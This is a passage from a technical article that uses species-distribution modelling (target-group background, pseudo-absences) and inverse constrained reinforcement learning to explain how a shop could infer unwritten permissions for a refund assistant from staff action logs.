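| Generalized additive model | 0.699 | 0.737 |

The average gains look small, but the choice of background affected the score slightly more than the choice of model did. The gains were largest where the records were most biased. In Ontario, where records cluster in the populous south, the Maxent score for the golden-crowned kinglet rose from 0.34 to 0.84. This bird lives across most of the province, but the original model had largely reproduced the map of where people look for birds and did worse than guessing. The corrected map was much closer to the bird's known range, though it gave high scores to the far northeast, where there is little evidence of breeding.

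Correcting with the target group improved the models even in Switzerland, where the records were extensive and careful but came only from forested areas. The average score dropped only in South America, for two of the models, and the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the improvement may have come from the similarity between the test and training data rather than from correcting the bias. The test surveys covered much the same kinds of places as the training records, so a background drawn from those places also focused the models on the test conditions. Phillips and colleagues think this contributed to the gain for three of the four models, but that correcting the bias is enough to explain the gain for Maxent.

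They also found that biased test data can hide the improvement. When they scored Maxent on how well it distinguished the surveyed presences from random points instead of from real absences, the corrected models got 0.72 and the uncorrected ones 0.82. The uncorrected models had learned where people look, which raised their scores on this test. A developer who tests an assistant against randomly generated commands could make the same mistake.

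More recent evidence supports this. In the global plant benchmark that Arens and colleagues assembled, a neural network trained with random background points scored 80.1 out of 100 on the same measure. It scored 85.5 with target-group points, and adding random points to those lowered the score to 84.5.

### When the correction misleads

Target-group background removes the effect of uneven recording but introduces a bias from the group itself. In an example from Warton and colleagues, a species occupies 20% of the grid cells in each of two habitats, but the second habitat has twice as many species overall. The species makes up half of all records in the first habitat and a quarter in the second, so the corrected model wrongly estimates that it is half as common in the second.

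The same thing could happen to the shop's corrected figures. If the night shift also handled 50 routine address changes, the night log would have 150 entries, and the rate for store credit would drop from 2% to 1.3% without anyone issuing less of it. The developer would do better to count only the cases in which a customer could have received store credit.

Botella, Joly and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in presence-only niche models related to sampling effort and species niches*, work out the general rule. Let $f$ describe how the density of the species varies across environments, $s$ how recording effort varies, and $a$ how the combined density of the target group varies. With a large amount of data, a model with uniform background points tends towards

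$$f \times s,$$

while a model that uses all the target group's records as background tends towards

$$f / a.$$

Recording effort cancels out of the second formula. If the group is equally dense in every environment, $a$ is constant and the model recovers $f$. Otherwise, the model underestimates $f$ where the group is common and overestimates it where the group is rare.

They illustrate this with simulated species on an environmental scale from −5 to 5, using 20,000 records per simulation so that chance has almost no effect. In one case, the species follows a bell curve centered at −4 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the observers follow one centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying the two curves gives a peak at about −1.2, so the model with a uniform background places the species much too close to the observers. With an almost evenly spread target group, the estimate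 is nearly correct.

The results change when the group has a strong preference. Suppose a species does best at −1, again with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the target group is centred on 0. If the group's standard deviation is 2, dividing the curves moves the species' apparent optimum to about −2.3 and widens its apparent range by half. If the group's standard deviation is 1, the group's density falls faster than the species' density, and the quotient rises towards both ends of the scale. It is highest at −5, where the species' true density is only about 3% of its peak.

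This second error is more dangerous for a refund assistant. Suppose refunds make up 200 of the 800 logged actions on orders of around $20, and 3 of the 4 on orders of around $2,000. Judged by their share of logged actions, refunds look three times as acceptable for the expensive orders, because staff rarely do anything else with them. Correcting for the number of logged actions would then encourage the assistant to treat forbidden refunds as permitted on the orders where a mistake costs most.

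Botella and colleagues advise choosing a group that is abundant across the widest possible range of environments. They say the group should include the species itself and, if possible, generalists. They advise against the method when the species lives in environments at the margin of the group's range. *Applying the maximum entropy principle to neural networks enhances multi-species distribution models* (2024) adds that the method should work when observers report the group and the species together, as in a citizen-science project on a single biological group. In the shop, order lookups would be a good comparison if staff make them on every shift and for orders of every size, and if the same software logs them.

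In *Contemporary Anopheles vector species distribution in Scotland*, Killen, Kirby and colleagues (2026) mapped two mosquito species that can carry malaria. They drew ten pseudo-absences per sighting, mostly from areas with many sightings, reasoning that people search more there. But sightings are also dense where mosquitoes are common, so by the formula above, such a background would cancel part of the mosquitoes' real preference along with the search bias.

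Warton and colleagues include the distances to the nearest main road and urban area as variables in the model, then make predictions as though every place were next to both. This method doesn't use a target group. In a test on 62 plant species near Sydney, its predictions were better than an uncorrected model's for 52 species and better than a target-group method's for 40. However, its predictions for four species were so much worse than the target-group method's that the average difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

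The shop could do the same by including the shift as a variable and predicting as though every request came in by day. But its predictions would miss any rule that applies only at night. If store credit needs a manager's approval and managers work only by day, the shift affects both what is allowed and how much gets logged, and the shop cannot separate the two effects using the log alone.

An action that never appears is a slightly different problem, because zero divided by any background is still zero. Here we can use similar actions to count how many chances there were to record it. If the log contains 400 searches and edits of customer records but no exports, it evidently covers the customer database.

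Even where coverage is good, a missing record doesn't confirm that a species is absent. Some sites in Phillips and colleagues' data were research stations with near-complete species lists, where a species missing from the list probably was absent. When they counted every target-group site without a record of the species as a true absence, the scores barely changed. Soberón and Peterson would accept a missing record as a true absence only in well-explored regions with dense, detailed data.

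### What the developer has to record

Besides a list of completed actions, each of these corrections requires information about what could have happened and what the log could have captured. This information is hard to reconstruct later, so the shop has to record it along with the actions.

For each entry, the log should record which commands the employee's account could run at that moment and which would have applied to the case. If the log shows that store credit was an available option in 300 cases, 300 is a much better denominator than the total number of log entries. The shop should also record when and why it added or removed permissions, because a button removed for privacy is evidence of a rule, unlike one that never existed.

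The log should also record who took each action, at least by role, and list the staff and programs it doesn't cover. If only trainees use the logged terminal, an action may be missing because trainees pass it to someone else. If managers work on an unlogged terminal, everything that only managers are allowed to do will be missing from the data.

Finally, the shop needs a record of when logging was on, including hours in which nothing happened. Without it, the shop can't tell whether an empty file means that staff took no action or that the logger was off.

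A short period of complete recording would also help. Fithian and colleagues combined their biased records with 32,612 systematically surveyed sites, assuming that recording effort was uneven in a similar way for all 36 species. This was only roughly true, since at least one species had more coastal records than the shared bias could explain. Pooling the data still substantially improved predictions for species with few survey records of their own. They note that even a small amount of unbiased data can help a lot when recording effort varies with the environment.

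The shop's equivalent would be to log every program on every shift for a week or two, then use that record to estimate what the ordinary log misses. If staff do export the list every Friday, the fuller record would probably show it.

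## Inferring prohibitions from rewards the demonstrator passed up

Suppose the log shows that staff never refund more than $200 themselves. They pass every larger refund to the manager, which adds ten minutes, although their software would let them finish in seconds. Staff want to clear the queue, so their acceptance of this delay strongly suggests that a rule forbids large refunds without the manager. The absence of exports is much weaker evidence of a rule against exporting, because exports don't speed up refunds.

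*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* builds on this difference. It infers constraints from the behaviour of a reward-seeking demonstrator who obeys them. An action the demonstrator didn't take suggests a prohibition mainly when it would have earned more reward.

### Rewards, costs and budgets

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The usual mathematical setting is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the shop, the state might be everything on the screen about a case, and the reward might be one point per resolved case minus a small penalty for each minute. A *policy* is a way of choosing an action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states and actions.

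A *constrained* decision process adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a budget $\epsilon$. The best policy $\pi$ then solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \epsilon,$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. If costs are never negative, a budget of zero creates a *hard* constraint, which puts every action with a positive cost off limits. A larger budget creates a *soft* constraint, which tolerates some costly actions as long as the expected total stays within the budget. A ban on refunding the wrong card is hard, while a limit on the average amount of goodwill credit is soft. Most of the methods below look for hard constraints.

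Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning finds a policy given a reward and constraints, while the inverse problem is to infer the constraints from the reward and demonstrations. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually assume the reward is known because many combinations of rewards and constraints fit the same demonstrations. For example, if staff never phone customers, a rule may forbid calls or the staff may simply hate the phone. A method that infers both the rule and the reward could settle on either explanation.

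### Plan, compare, forbid, repeat

Most of these methods share a loop:

1. Find the most rewarding plan that obeys the prohibitions inferred so far. At the start there are none.
2. Compare the plan with the demonstrations.
3. Forbid something that the plan includes and the demonstrations avoid.
4. Repeat until the plan resembles the demonstrations.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a path across a grid. The first plan is the direct route from start to goal. The expert took a detour, so the method forbids a region on the direct route. The next plan avoids that region by another path that the expert didn't take, so the method forbids a region on that path too. This repeats until the planner takes the expert's route.

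In the shop, the first plan for a $300 refund is to pay it in one payment. Staff never do this, so the method forbids single refunds above $200. The planner's second plan is to split it into two refunds of $150 on the same order. Staff don't do this either, so the method forbids second refunds on an order. The third plan is to pass the case to the manager, and the loop stops because staff do the same.

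The second prohibition is too broad, though, because it also blocks splitting a refund between the two cards used for a purchase, which the shop allows. The demonstrations showed that paying $150 twice was wrong but not why, so the description of what was wrong depended on the method.

### How strongly an avoided shortcut suggests a rule

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a way to rank possible prohibitions. They assume that the demonstrator chooses among permitted trajectories partly at random, with better ones exponentially more likely. If $C$ is the set of prohibitions, a permitted trajectory $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ has probability

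$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},$$

and a forbidden one has probability zero. $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all permitted trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ describes how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. At zero the choice is completely random, and at very high values the demonstrator almost always chooses the best trajectory. Statisticians call this a maximum-entropy model, because it describes the most random behaviour that still earns a given average reward.

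Forbidding something that no demonstration contains makes $Z(C)$ smaller and so makes every demonstration more probable. If an unconstrained demonstrator would have broken the new prohibition with probability $p$ each time, adding it multiplies the likelihood of $N$ demonstrations by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-p}\right)^N.$$

The best candidate is therefore the prohibition that an unconstrained demonstrator would have broken most often.

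Suppose a demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ chooses ten times between a normal route and a shortcut worth $d$ units more, and avoids the shortcut every time. A demonstrator who was free to take the shortcut would do so each time with probability $e^d/(1+e^d)$, while one who was forbidden to take it never would. The likelihood ratio in favour of a prohibition is therefore $(1+e^d)^{10}$. The last column of the table shows the resulting probability of a prohibition for a developer who initially put it at 1%.

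| The shortcut | Chance of taking it each time, if allowed | Likelihood ratio after ten avoidances | Probability that it is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 3 units | 95% | About $10^{13}$ | Almost 100% |
| Makes no difference | 50% | 1,024 | 91% |
| Costs 3 units more | 5% | About 1.6 | 1.6% |

The middle row looks surprisingly strong because an indifferent demonstrator with only two options would take the shortcut half the time. With 1,000 equally good options, avoiding a particular one ten times gives a ratio of only 1.01. The many useless commands in the shop's software are closer to this second case.

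The 1.6 in the last row comes entirely from the mistakes the model expects. It assumes that demonstrators who are free to take a shortcut that leaves them worse off will take it by mistake about once in 21 tries, so ten tries without that mistake count slightly in favour of a rule. Over 1,000 tries, the same reasoning gives a ratio of about $10^{21}$, even though careful staff might never make that mistake even without a rule. The first row also depends heavily on $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1, which describes a much more erratic demonstrator, reduces the ratio for the shortcut that saves 3 units from $10^{13}$ to about 5,100.

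### Starting with no prohibitions

Scobee and Sastry point out that an unrestricted search for the prohibitions that maximize the likelihood of the demonstrations would always end by forbidding every combination of state and action missing from them. They avoid this with a greedy method that aims for a small set of prohibitions. The method starts with an empty set and considers forbidding one state, action or feature at a time. In each round it adds the candidate that an unconstrained demonstrator would be most likely to violate, ignoring trajectories already ruled out. It stops when the next addition would bring the predicted behaviour only slightly closer to the demonstrations. The resulting set always rules out at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size would.

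They tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid, using 100 simulated journeys from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The inferred constraints matched real ones, but the method missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. A traveler heading right would have little reason to make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the journeys was weak evidence of a ban.

In another test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry first estimated the walkers' reward from walks without the obstacle. The method then detected an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it missed some blocked cells and wrongly forbade three free ones. With a lower stopping threshold, it would have found more of the obstacle but probably also forbidden more of the free floor.

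Starting with an empty set creates a *permissive default*, under which an action is allowed unless there is evidence that it is forbidden. The method finds only rules that kept the demonstrators from a reward, so it can miss privacy rules that matter a lot. Exporting the customer list, for example, earns nothing in a refund case, so the planner would hardly ever do it, and the method would not add a prohibition against it. When a muddled request later makes an export look useful, the assistant will have no prohibition to stop it.

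### Replacing the list with a neural network

A list of forbidden cells works for a small grid, but not for a robot whose joints can take any angle. Anwar and colleagues replace the list with a neural network that gives each combination of state and action a score $\zeta$ between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). In each round, they train a policy to maximize reward under the current scores, then adjust the network to raise the scores of the expert's trajectories and lower those of the policy's trajectories. Once the policy behaves like the expert, the two adjustments cancel out.

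They also penalise the network for every score below 1, so that it forbids as little as possible. The neural version therefore also permits behaviour by default, and the network has to generalise to cases that neither the expert nor the policy reached.

One of their tests used a racetrack with dollar tiles that give a reward each time an agent drives onto them. The agent was meant to drive laps, but without constraints it earned more by going back and forth over a single tile. Demonstrations of proper laps were enough for the method to learn a constraint that prevented this. The method also worked on two simulated robots, one with a 113-dimensional state. Both could run backwards more easily than forwards, and both learned from the expert not to run backwards past a fixed line.

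For comparison, Anwar and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to tell the expert's trajectories from those of an unconstrained agent. Agents that used this classifier as their constraint did much worse. One likely reason is that a classifier trained on the first plan has no examples of the second, as with the two refunds of $150.

The loop has to run policies that haven't yet learned the rules. That is harmless in a simulator, but a shop would need to simulate its customers, its managers and the banks, or let a partly trained assistant experiment with real cards.

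### Treating better alternatives as violations

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presents a method for inferring forbidden regions from demonstrations. If a demonstration earns the highest reward permitted for a task, then any way of doing the task that earns more and obeys the known rules must break an unknown one. The method generates such higher-reward trajectories, then looks for a forbidden region that all of them enter and no demonstration does. Each of these trajectories shows only that at least one of its steps is forbidden. It is most informative when it differs from the demonstration at a single step, because that step must then be the forbidden one.

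In one example, a grid of 25 cells has about 34 million possible forbidden regions. Four demonstrations alone left 256 possibilities, and adding the higher-reward trajectories that the demonstrator passed up left three. These differed only in which of two cells were forbidden, and no task on this grid could distinguish them because no higher-reward path went through just one of those cells.

They also prove that demonstrations can establish with certainty only the outer layer of a forbidden region, which is as deep as the demonstrator can move in one step. Any trajectory that goes deeper has to cross this layer, so the ban on the layer is enough to explain why the demonstrator stayed out. Similarly, if staff are not allowed to open an administration menu, you can't tell from the log which commands inside it would be forbidden on their own.

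### Learning constraints without unsafe data

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, combine this idea with neural networks. They learn the constraint only from demonstrations that obey it, without further experiments in the environment. They first train a model on the demonstrations to predict how each action changes the state. They then train a constraint network, $c$, whose output should be positive for forbidden cases and zero or negative for permitted ones.

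Part of the training uses the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions*, which describe the best solution to a constrained problem. Suppose staff can give upset customers any amount of goodwill credit, and larger credits work better. If staff always stop at exactly $20, where a little more would still help, then something must be holding them back. Leaving out the terms for how an action affects later states, the conditions are

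$$\nabla r = \lambda \nabla c, \qquad c \le 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda c = 0.$$

Here $\nabla r$ is the direction in which the reward rises fastest, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the constraint opposes movement in that direction. Under the last condition, $\lambda$ can be nonzero only at the boundary, where $c = 0$. If the demonstrator stops where the reward has levelled off, $\lambda$ can be zero, and there is no sign of a constraint. Zhang and colleagues train the network to satisfy an approximate version of these conditions at each recorded step. Training became unstable when they applied the exact conditions to whole trajectories.

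The conditions apply only at points the expert visited, so they reveal little about the rest of the environment. Zhang and colleagues therefore generate *counterfactuals*, which are things the expert could have done instead. They take 24 consecutive recorded steps, change the actions at random, and use the learned model to predict what would have happened. They score each alternative by its reward over the 24 steps plus an estimate of the reward still to come. Without this estimate, an assistant that closed a case without solving it would seem to have done well, even if the customer came back the next day. If an alternative scores higher than the expert's actions, they train the network to rate its steps, on average, as forbidden.

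A lemma justifies this inference. If the expert's trajectory is the best permitted one overall and all the scores are exact, any alternative that scores higher than the expert must break a constraint at some step. Otherwise, someone could follow the alternative, continue in the best permitted way, and earn more than the expert without breaking a constraint, which contradicts the assumption that the expert's trajectory was the best.

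Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four mazes with hidden forbidden regions. They measured the overlap between the learned and true regions on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The new method averaged 0.707. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns constraints from fixed data, averaged 0.425, even though it also received 7,000 recorded steps that could include violations. However, the test counted the highest-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden for every method, so it measured how well each method ranked positions but not how well it could decide how much of the maze to forbid.

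They also trained controllers for five simulated robot tasks and counted the steps that broke the hidden rule in each 1,000-step run.

| Robot | What the hidden rule forbids | Violations with ICSDICE | Violations with the new method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Moving forward too fast | 87.5 | 2.8 | 97% |
| Ant | Turning certain joints too fast | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81% |
| Hopper | Bending the foot too far | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84% |
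| Half-cheetah | Going back past a fixed line | 83.0 | 54.3 | 35% |
| Walker | Moving forward too fast | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56% |

The averages come from ten training runs with widely varying results, and the half-cheetah's improvement is small enough that it could be due to chance. The new method earned more reward than ICSDICE on the second and third tasks but less on the other three.

Here too, the earlier method, ICSDICE, had more data to learn constraints from. Both methods received 50,000 steps from the expert, and ICSDICE received another 200,000 that could include violations. But Zhang and colleagues then used those 200,000 steps to train the final controllers for both methods, after removing the ones that each learned constraint classified as forbidden. The robot results therefore show that the newer method can learn a constraint without unsafe data, but not that it can train a whole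 controller without such data.

The two parts of the training correct each other's errors. With counterfactuals alone, the network was good at ranking permitted cases above forbidden ones, but it rejected all 200,000 additional steps on all five tasks. With the optimality conditions alone, it ranked cases little better than chance on four tasks and allowed too many steps on four of the five. With both, the share of steps it allowed differed from the correct share by an average of 12 percentage points, compared with 53 for counterfactuals alone and 23 for the conditions alone.

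### When the assumptions fail

Zhang and colleagues don't expect the lemma's assumptions to hold exactly in practice. They checked the selected alternatives against the hidden rules and found that 92% to 100% contained a violation, depending on the task. But their experts were programs trained to maximize a reward formula that the researchers had written, whereas shop staff aren't trained that way or rewarded by a formula.

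A developer can only guess the reward, meaning what matters to staff. If the developer believes that a shortcut saves 3 units, ten avoidances seem to favour a rule against it by $10^{13}$ to 1. If the shortcut annoys customers and is 3 units worse than the alternative, the correct figure is 1.6 to 1. Zhang and colleagues tested their method with a learned reward instead of the exact one. Violations rose on all five robot tasks, and on two of them they exceeded those of ICSDICE. Training the learned reward to match the true reward's slopes as well as its values brought violations back down, but knowing those slopes means already knowing a lot about the reward. Some other methods need no reward because they allow only blends of demonstrated behaviour.

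The dynamics model, which predicts what each action does, is trained only on permitted behaviour, so it may be wrong about counterfactuals that deliberately depart from that behaviour. Suppose it predicts that a refund to a different card would close a case at once, when the bank would actually reject it. Staff avoid such refunds because they fail, but the method would conclude that a rule forbids them. Underestimating how well a forbidden action would work is more dangerous, because the action then won't appear to earn more reward than the expert's behaviour and may never be marked as forbidden. Random outcomes are a further problem, since Scobee and Sastry's likelihood is exact only when every action has a certain result.

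Suppose the expert demonstrators are staff who spend six minutes finding each order by scrolling through a list, because nobody has told them about a search box that would take two. Using the search box is faster than what they do, so the method marks it as forbidden. It will do the same to any other permitted improvement the staff have missed.

Chou and colleagues offer a partial correction for experts whose inefficiency has a known limit. If a demonstration takes at most $1+\delta$ times as long as the fastest permitted way, only alternatives that take less than the demonstration's time divided by $1+\delta$ are certain to be forbidden. A developer who assumes that staff take at most 50% longer than necessary would set $\delta$ to 0.5. For a six-minute demonstration, the cutoff is then four minutes, so the two-minute search would still look forbidden. Setting $\delta$ to 2 lowers the cutoff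 to two minutes, and the search no longer looks forbidden, but the method also can no longer be certain that a forbidden three-minute shortcut is forbidden.

Chou and colleagues also tested a probabilistic version of their method on people steering a simulated car. They treated paths that scored more than 10% better than the driver's as certainly unsafe, and gave paths with scores closer to the driver's a lower probability of being unsafe. The learned map was less accurate than in their other experiments, as they expected.

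The softmax model allows for occasional random mistakes but not systematic ones, because it treats each choice as independent. If staff don't know about a shortcut, all ten avoidances have the same cause. Suppose there is a 5% chance that they have never heard of it. Then the chance of seeing ten avoidances is at least 5% even if the shortcut is allowed, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 20, however often the same staff avoid it. A developer who started with a 1% probability that the shortcut is forbidden would end at about 17% instead of near-certainty.

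### Learning from several tasks and several people

Observing more clerks can help if they learned the job separately. If each of three clerks had an independent 5% chance of not knowing about the shortcut, the limit on the ratio would rise from 20 to 8,000, but it might stay at 20 if the same trainer taught all three.

A wider range of tasks also helps, because someone doing a single job has no reason to come close to breaking most of the rules. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates whether it is making toast or washing up. They train one policy for each task and look for a single constraint that best separates all the policies' behaviour from the experts'. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*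 (2025) adopts this method and describes the constraint as a classifier that distinguishes the learner's states from the expert's, which is close to positive-unlabeled learning.

Kim and colleagues tested the method in a simulated maze whose walls an ant-like robot could pass through for a penalty. From demonstrations of one journey, the method learned imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten journeys in the study. Learning a separate constraint from each journey and then combining them also failed, because the combined constraint still contained the imaginary walls. Learning one constraint from all ten journeys together roughly recovered the real maze.

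Recovering a constraint exactly requires far more. Kim and colleagues show that this is possible with as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, provided the constraint limits every expert and no policy is a mixture of the others. A shop with 1,000 kinds of case and four actions would need 4,000 such policies. They consider exact recovery too strong a goal. If tasks are drawn at random from some source, far fewer policies can be enough to make the learner about as safe as the experts, on average, on new tasks from that source.

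This aim also makes imperfect experts less of a problem. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to an expert's actions, the method didn't recover the exact constraint, but the resulting policy was as safe as the expert and earned more reward. Their guarantee compares the learner with the expert, so it holds even if the expert isn't optimal. However, it doesn't rule out the learner forbidding harmless actions in other tasks.

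Demonstrators may also want different things while doing the same task. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulate walkers who all avoid water, although some prefer grass and others rocks. Their method sorts the unlabeled journeys into groups with similar preferences and looks for prohibitions that explain all the groups together. On a small grid, its average squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an extension of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method.

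However, modelling the two preferences separately doesn't seem to explain this improvement. The error was 0.0267 when Shah and colleagues treated all the walkers as a single type and 0.0233 when they used two types, a small difference given how much the results varied. Learning the reward from the demonstrations, instead of fixing it in advance, may have mattered more. About 13% of the cells that the two-type version forbade were actually permitted, including ordinary ground that neither kind of walker had any reason to visit.

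The shop can look for tasks in which a suspected prohibition would be hard to obey. A ban on exports would be hard to obey when sending the monthly newsletter, because the staff need hundreds of email addresses. If they copy the addresses one at a time while an export button is in plain view, a few days of their log would be better evidence of a privacy rule than years of logged refunds. If they use the button, exports are allowed at least for newsletters.

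## Choosing stand-ins for the missing violations

Methods that infer rules from rewards require the developer to know what staff want, and they miss rules that staff can follow without losing any reward. The shop could instead ignore rewards and train a classifier to tell its 1,000 logged actions from comparison cases, such as 10,000 random commands that its software would accept. Logistic regression, a common choice in ecology, uses an action's features to estimate the probability that it came from the log rather than the comparison set. The result depends heavily on where the comparison cases come from and what the developer assumes them to be.

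### Background samples and pseudo-absences

*USE*, a paper on sampling for habitat models, distinguishes two kinds of comparison case, background points and pseudo-absences, though ecologists often use the terms as synonyms. Background points come from the whole range of available conditions, including places where the species lives, while pseudo-absences come from places that the modeller believes are unsuitable.

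Random commands make a fair background sample but can make very poor pseudo-absences. If the shop permits 90% of available commands, a developer who labels all 10,000 random commands as violations will mislabel about 9,000 of them.

Suppose the log is a fair sample of permitted actions and the features separate permitted actions perfectly from forbidden ones. For every logged action, the comparison set then contains nine of the same kind, so an ideal classifier scores every permitted action at 10% and every forbidden action at zero. An assistant that treats the score as the probability that an action is permitted, and acts only above 50%, will never act. If the developer had generated only 1,000 random commands, permitted actions would have scored 53% and the same assistant would have made no mistakes. The classifier ranks the actions correctly in both cases, but the scores depend on how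 many commands the developer generated.

This confusion seems to have distorted at least one result in AI. Anwar and colleagues reported that agents did much worse with an ordinary classifier as their constraint than with the full method. But when Peng and Billard reran the test with the half-cheetah robot, they found that the two learned constraints were about equally accurate. Once the agent behaved like the expert, the same permitted states appeared in both the expert's data and the agent's, so the classifier scored them at about 0.5. The training procedure treated this score as a partial violation and kept raising the penalty, which reduced the agent's reward. When Peng and Billard counted only scores below 0.2 as violations, the reward recovered to the level of the full method.

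### Where to draw the points, and how many

Drawing points at random requires the fewest assumptions, and biomodhub's *vignette pseudoAbsences*, a guide to the modelling package biomod2, recommends it as the default when little is known about the species or the sampling. However, some of the points land where the species lives.

A distance buffer reduces this risk by excluding everything close to a sighting. In *A machine learning approach to managing game bird introductions*, Smith, Cropper and Moulton (2025) modelled where the chukar partridge could settle in Washington State. They excluded everywhere within 5 kilometres of each sighting, roughly the minimum distance a chukar moves in a day. They also used an environmental filter, which excludes places whose conditions resemble those at the sightings.

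According to biomodhub, both kinds of exclusion assume that the records already cover everywhere the species lives, geographically or environmentally. For the shop, the 1,000 actions would have to include every kind of refund that staff may make. But the log contains no refund split between two cards, so an environmental filter would probably accept split refunds as stand-in violations.

Some evidence favours careful selection. *Novel Three-Step Pseudo-Absence Selection Technique for Improved Species Distribution Modelling* combines a distance limit, an environmental filter and clustering, and reports better predictions across seven models. It also cites studies in which random points worked best, particularly with logistic regression.

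Barbet-Massin, Jiguet and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting pseudo-absences for species distribution models*, compared the options on simulated species, whose true distributions they knew. They varied the number and bias of the presences, the number of pseudo-absences and how these were chosen, and measured the accuracy of seven modelling techniques. For regression, the selection method mattered most, and random selection gave the most reliable maps. They recommend using many pseudo-absences, such as 10,000, weighted so that together they count as much as the presences. With 1,000 logged actions, each of 10,000 random commands would count as a tenth of a logged action. For classification and machine-learning methods, such as boosted trees, the number of pseudo-absences mattered most, and averaging several runs with fewer pseudo-absences worked better.

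The size of the region also matters. VanDerWal, Shoo and colleagues (2009), in *Selecting pseudo-absence data for presence-only distribution modeling*, modelled 12 species from the Australian Wet Tropics and varied how far from the sightings the points could lie. The models performed best with a region of intermediate size. As the region grew, the models became simpler, until two variables dominated them. This is probably because points from a very small region have almost the same conditions as the sightings, while most points from a very large one differ from them in some obvious way.

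### Why distant pseudo-absences make a model look accurate

Suppose staff may refund up to $200 without the manager, and the developer uses refunds above $5,000 as stand-in violations. A classifier that puts the limit at $2,600 separates the two groups perfectly and will get a perfect score on any test cases drawn the same way, but it will permit a forbidden refund of $300. Because the amount alone separates the groups, training also doesn't require the classifier to learn anything about receipts.

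Chefaoui and Lobo (2008), in *Assessing the effects of pseudo-absences on predictive distribution model performance*, found this pattern with *Graellsia isabelae*, a protected moth of Spanish pine forests. They had records from 136 grid cells and chose 1,360 pseudo-absences in seven ways. With random pseudo-absences, the model predicted 68,400 square kilometres of suitable habitat. Four of the other sets came from cells that a preliminary model had rated as poor habitat on a scale from 0 to 100. When the pseudo-absences came only from cells rated 10 or lower, the predicted area grew to 199,200 square kilometres. Allowing ratings of up to 40, which let in cells more like those with moths, reduced it to 113,200.

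The models with the larger maps had better scores. The six sets chosen with a preliminary model had an average AUC of 0.995, significantly higher than that of the random set. But Chefaoui and Lobo calculated these scores against the pseudo-absences themselves, and they warn that a high score doesn't mean the model would recognise true absences. The larger maps included the northwest of Spain, where nobody has collected the moth. The moth might be able to live there and never have arrived, so these maps could be right, but the AUC can't show whether they are.

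A simulation can show which way of choosing pseudo-absences works best, because the species' true distribution is known. *Do pseudo-absence selection strategies influence species distribution models and their predictions* (2009) simulated a species in sub-Saharan Africa whose distribution depends on three environmental variables, and trained models on 130 presences. In the "two-step" versions, the pseudo-absences came from places that a preliminary model had predicted to be unsuitable for the species.

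| Comparison cases | Variation explained in the training data | Accuracy at independent sites |
|---|---|---|
| True absences | 99% | Best |
| Random pseudo-absences | 14% | Second best, with an AUC of 0.97 |
| Two-step pseudo-absences | From below 50% to above 80% | Mostly worse than random |

The two-step models that fitted the training data best were the least accurate at the independent sites. A developer who ranked these methods by that fit would therefore put random points last, although they were the best substitute for true absences.

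Two studies of real species are consistent with this. *Species distribution models for invasive Eurasian watermilfoil* compared models of a lake weed built with pseudo-absences to models built with real absences. With distant pseudo-absences, a measure of warmth mattered far more than any other variable, while with nearby ones most variables mattered about equally. Random pseudo-absences came closest to the variable importance found with real absences. In *Predictive Habitat Modelling as a Tool to Assess the Change in Distribution*, a model of the horse mussel had a test AUC of 0.97 with pseudo-absences drawn from anywhere and 0.88 with ones drawn from within 20 kilometres of a record. The mussel records were the same, so much of the difference probably comes from nearby pseudo-absences being harder to tell apart from the records.

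Recent work has the same problem. To test their partridge models in Oregon, Smith and colleagues drew 10,000 pseudo-absences from across the state but again excluded everything within 5 kilometres of a sighting. The test therefore left out the places that are probably hardest to classify.

### Background points as a way to calculate an integral

Most of the difficulty about labels disappears if nobody treats the comparison points as absences in the first place. Warton and Shepherd showed how to do this with the model they used for the trees near Sydney, a *Poisson point process*. It treats the records as independent points whose expected number per square kilometre, $\lambda$, varies from place to place. Fitting the model to records at places $y_1, \dots, y_n$ in a region $A$ means maximizing

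$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \lambda(y_i) \; - \int_A \lambda(y)\, dy.$$

The sum is larger when the model predicts a high density where rangers recorded the tree. The integral is the total number of records the model predicts for the whole region. Subtracting it prevents the model from predicting a high density everywhere.

Temperature and rainfall vary too irregularly to integrate exactly, so the modeller approximates the integral by calculating $\lambda$ at many locations, called background points, multiplying each value by the area its point represents, and adding up the results. The background points supply only the environmental conditions at their locations, so it doesn't matter whether a tree is growing there.

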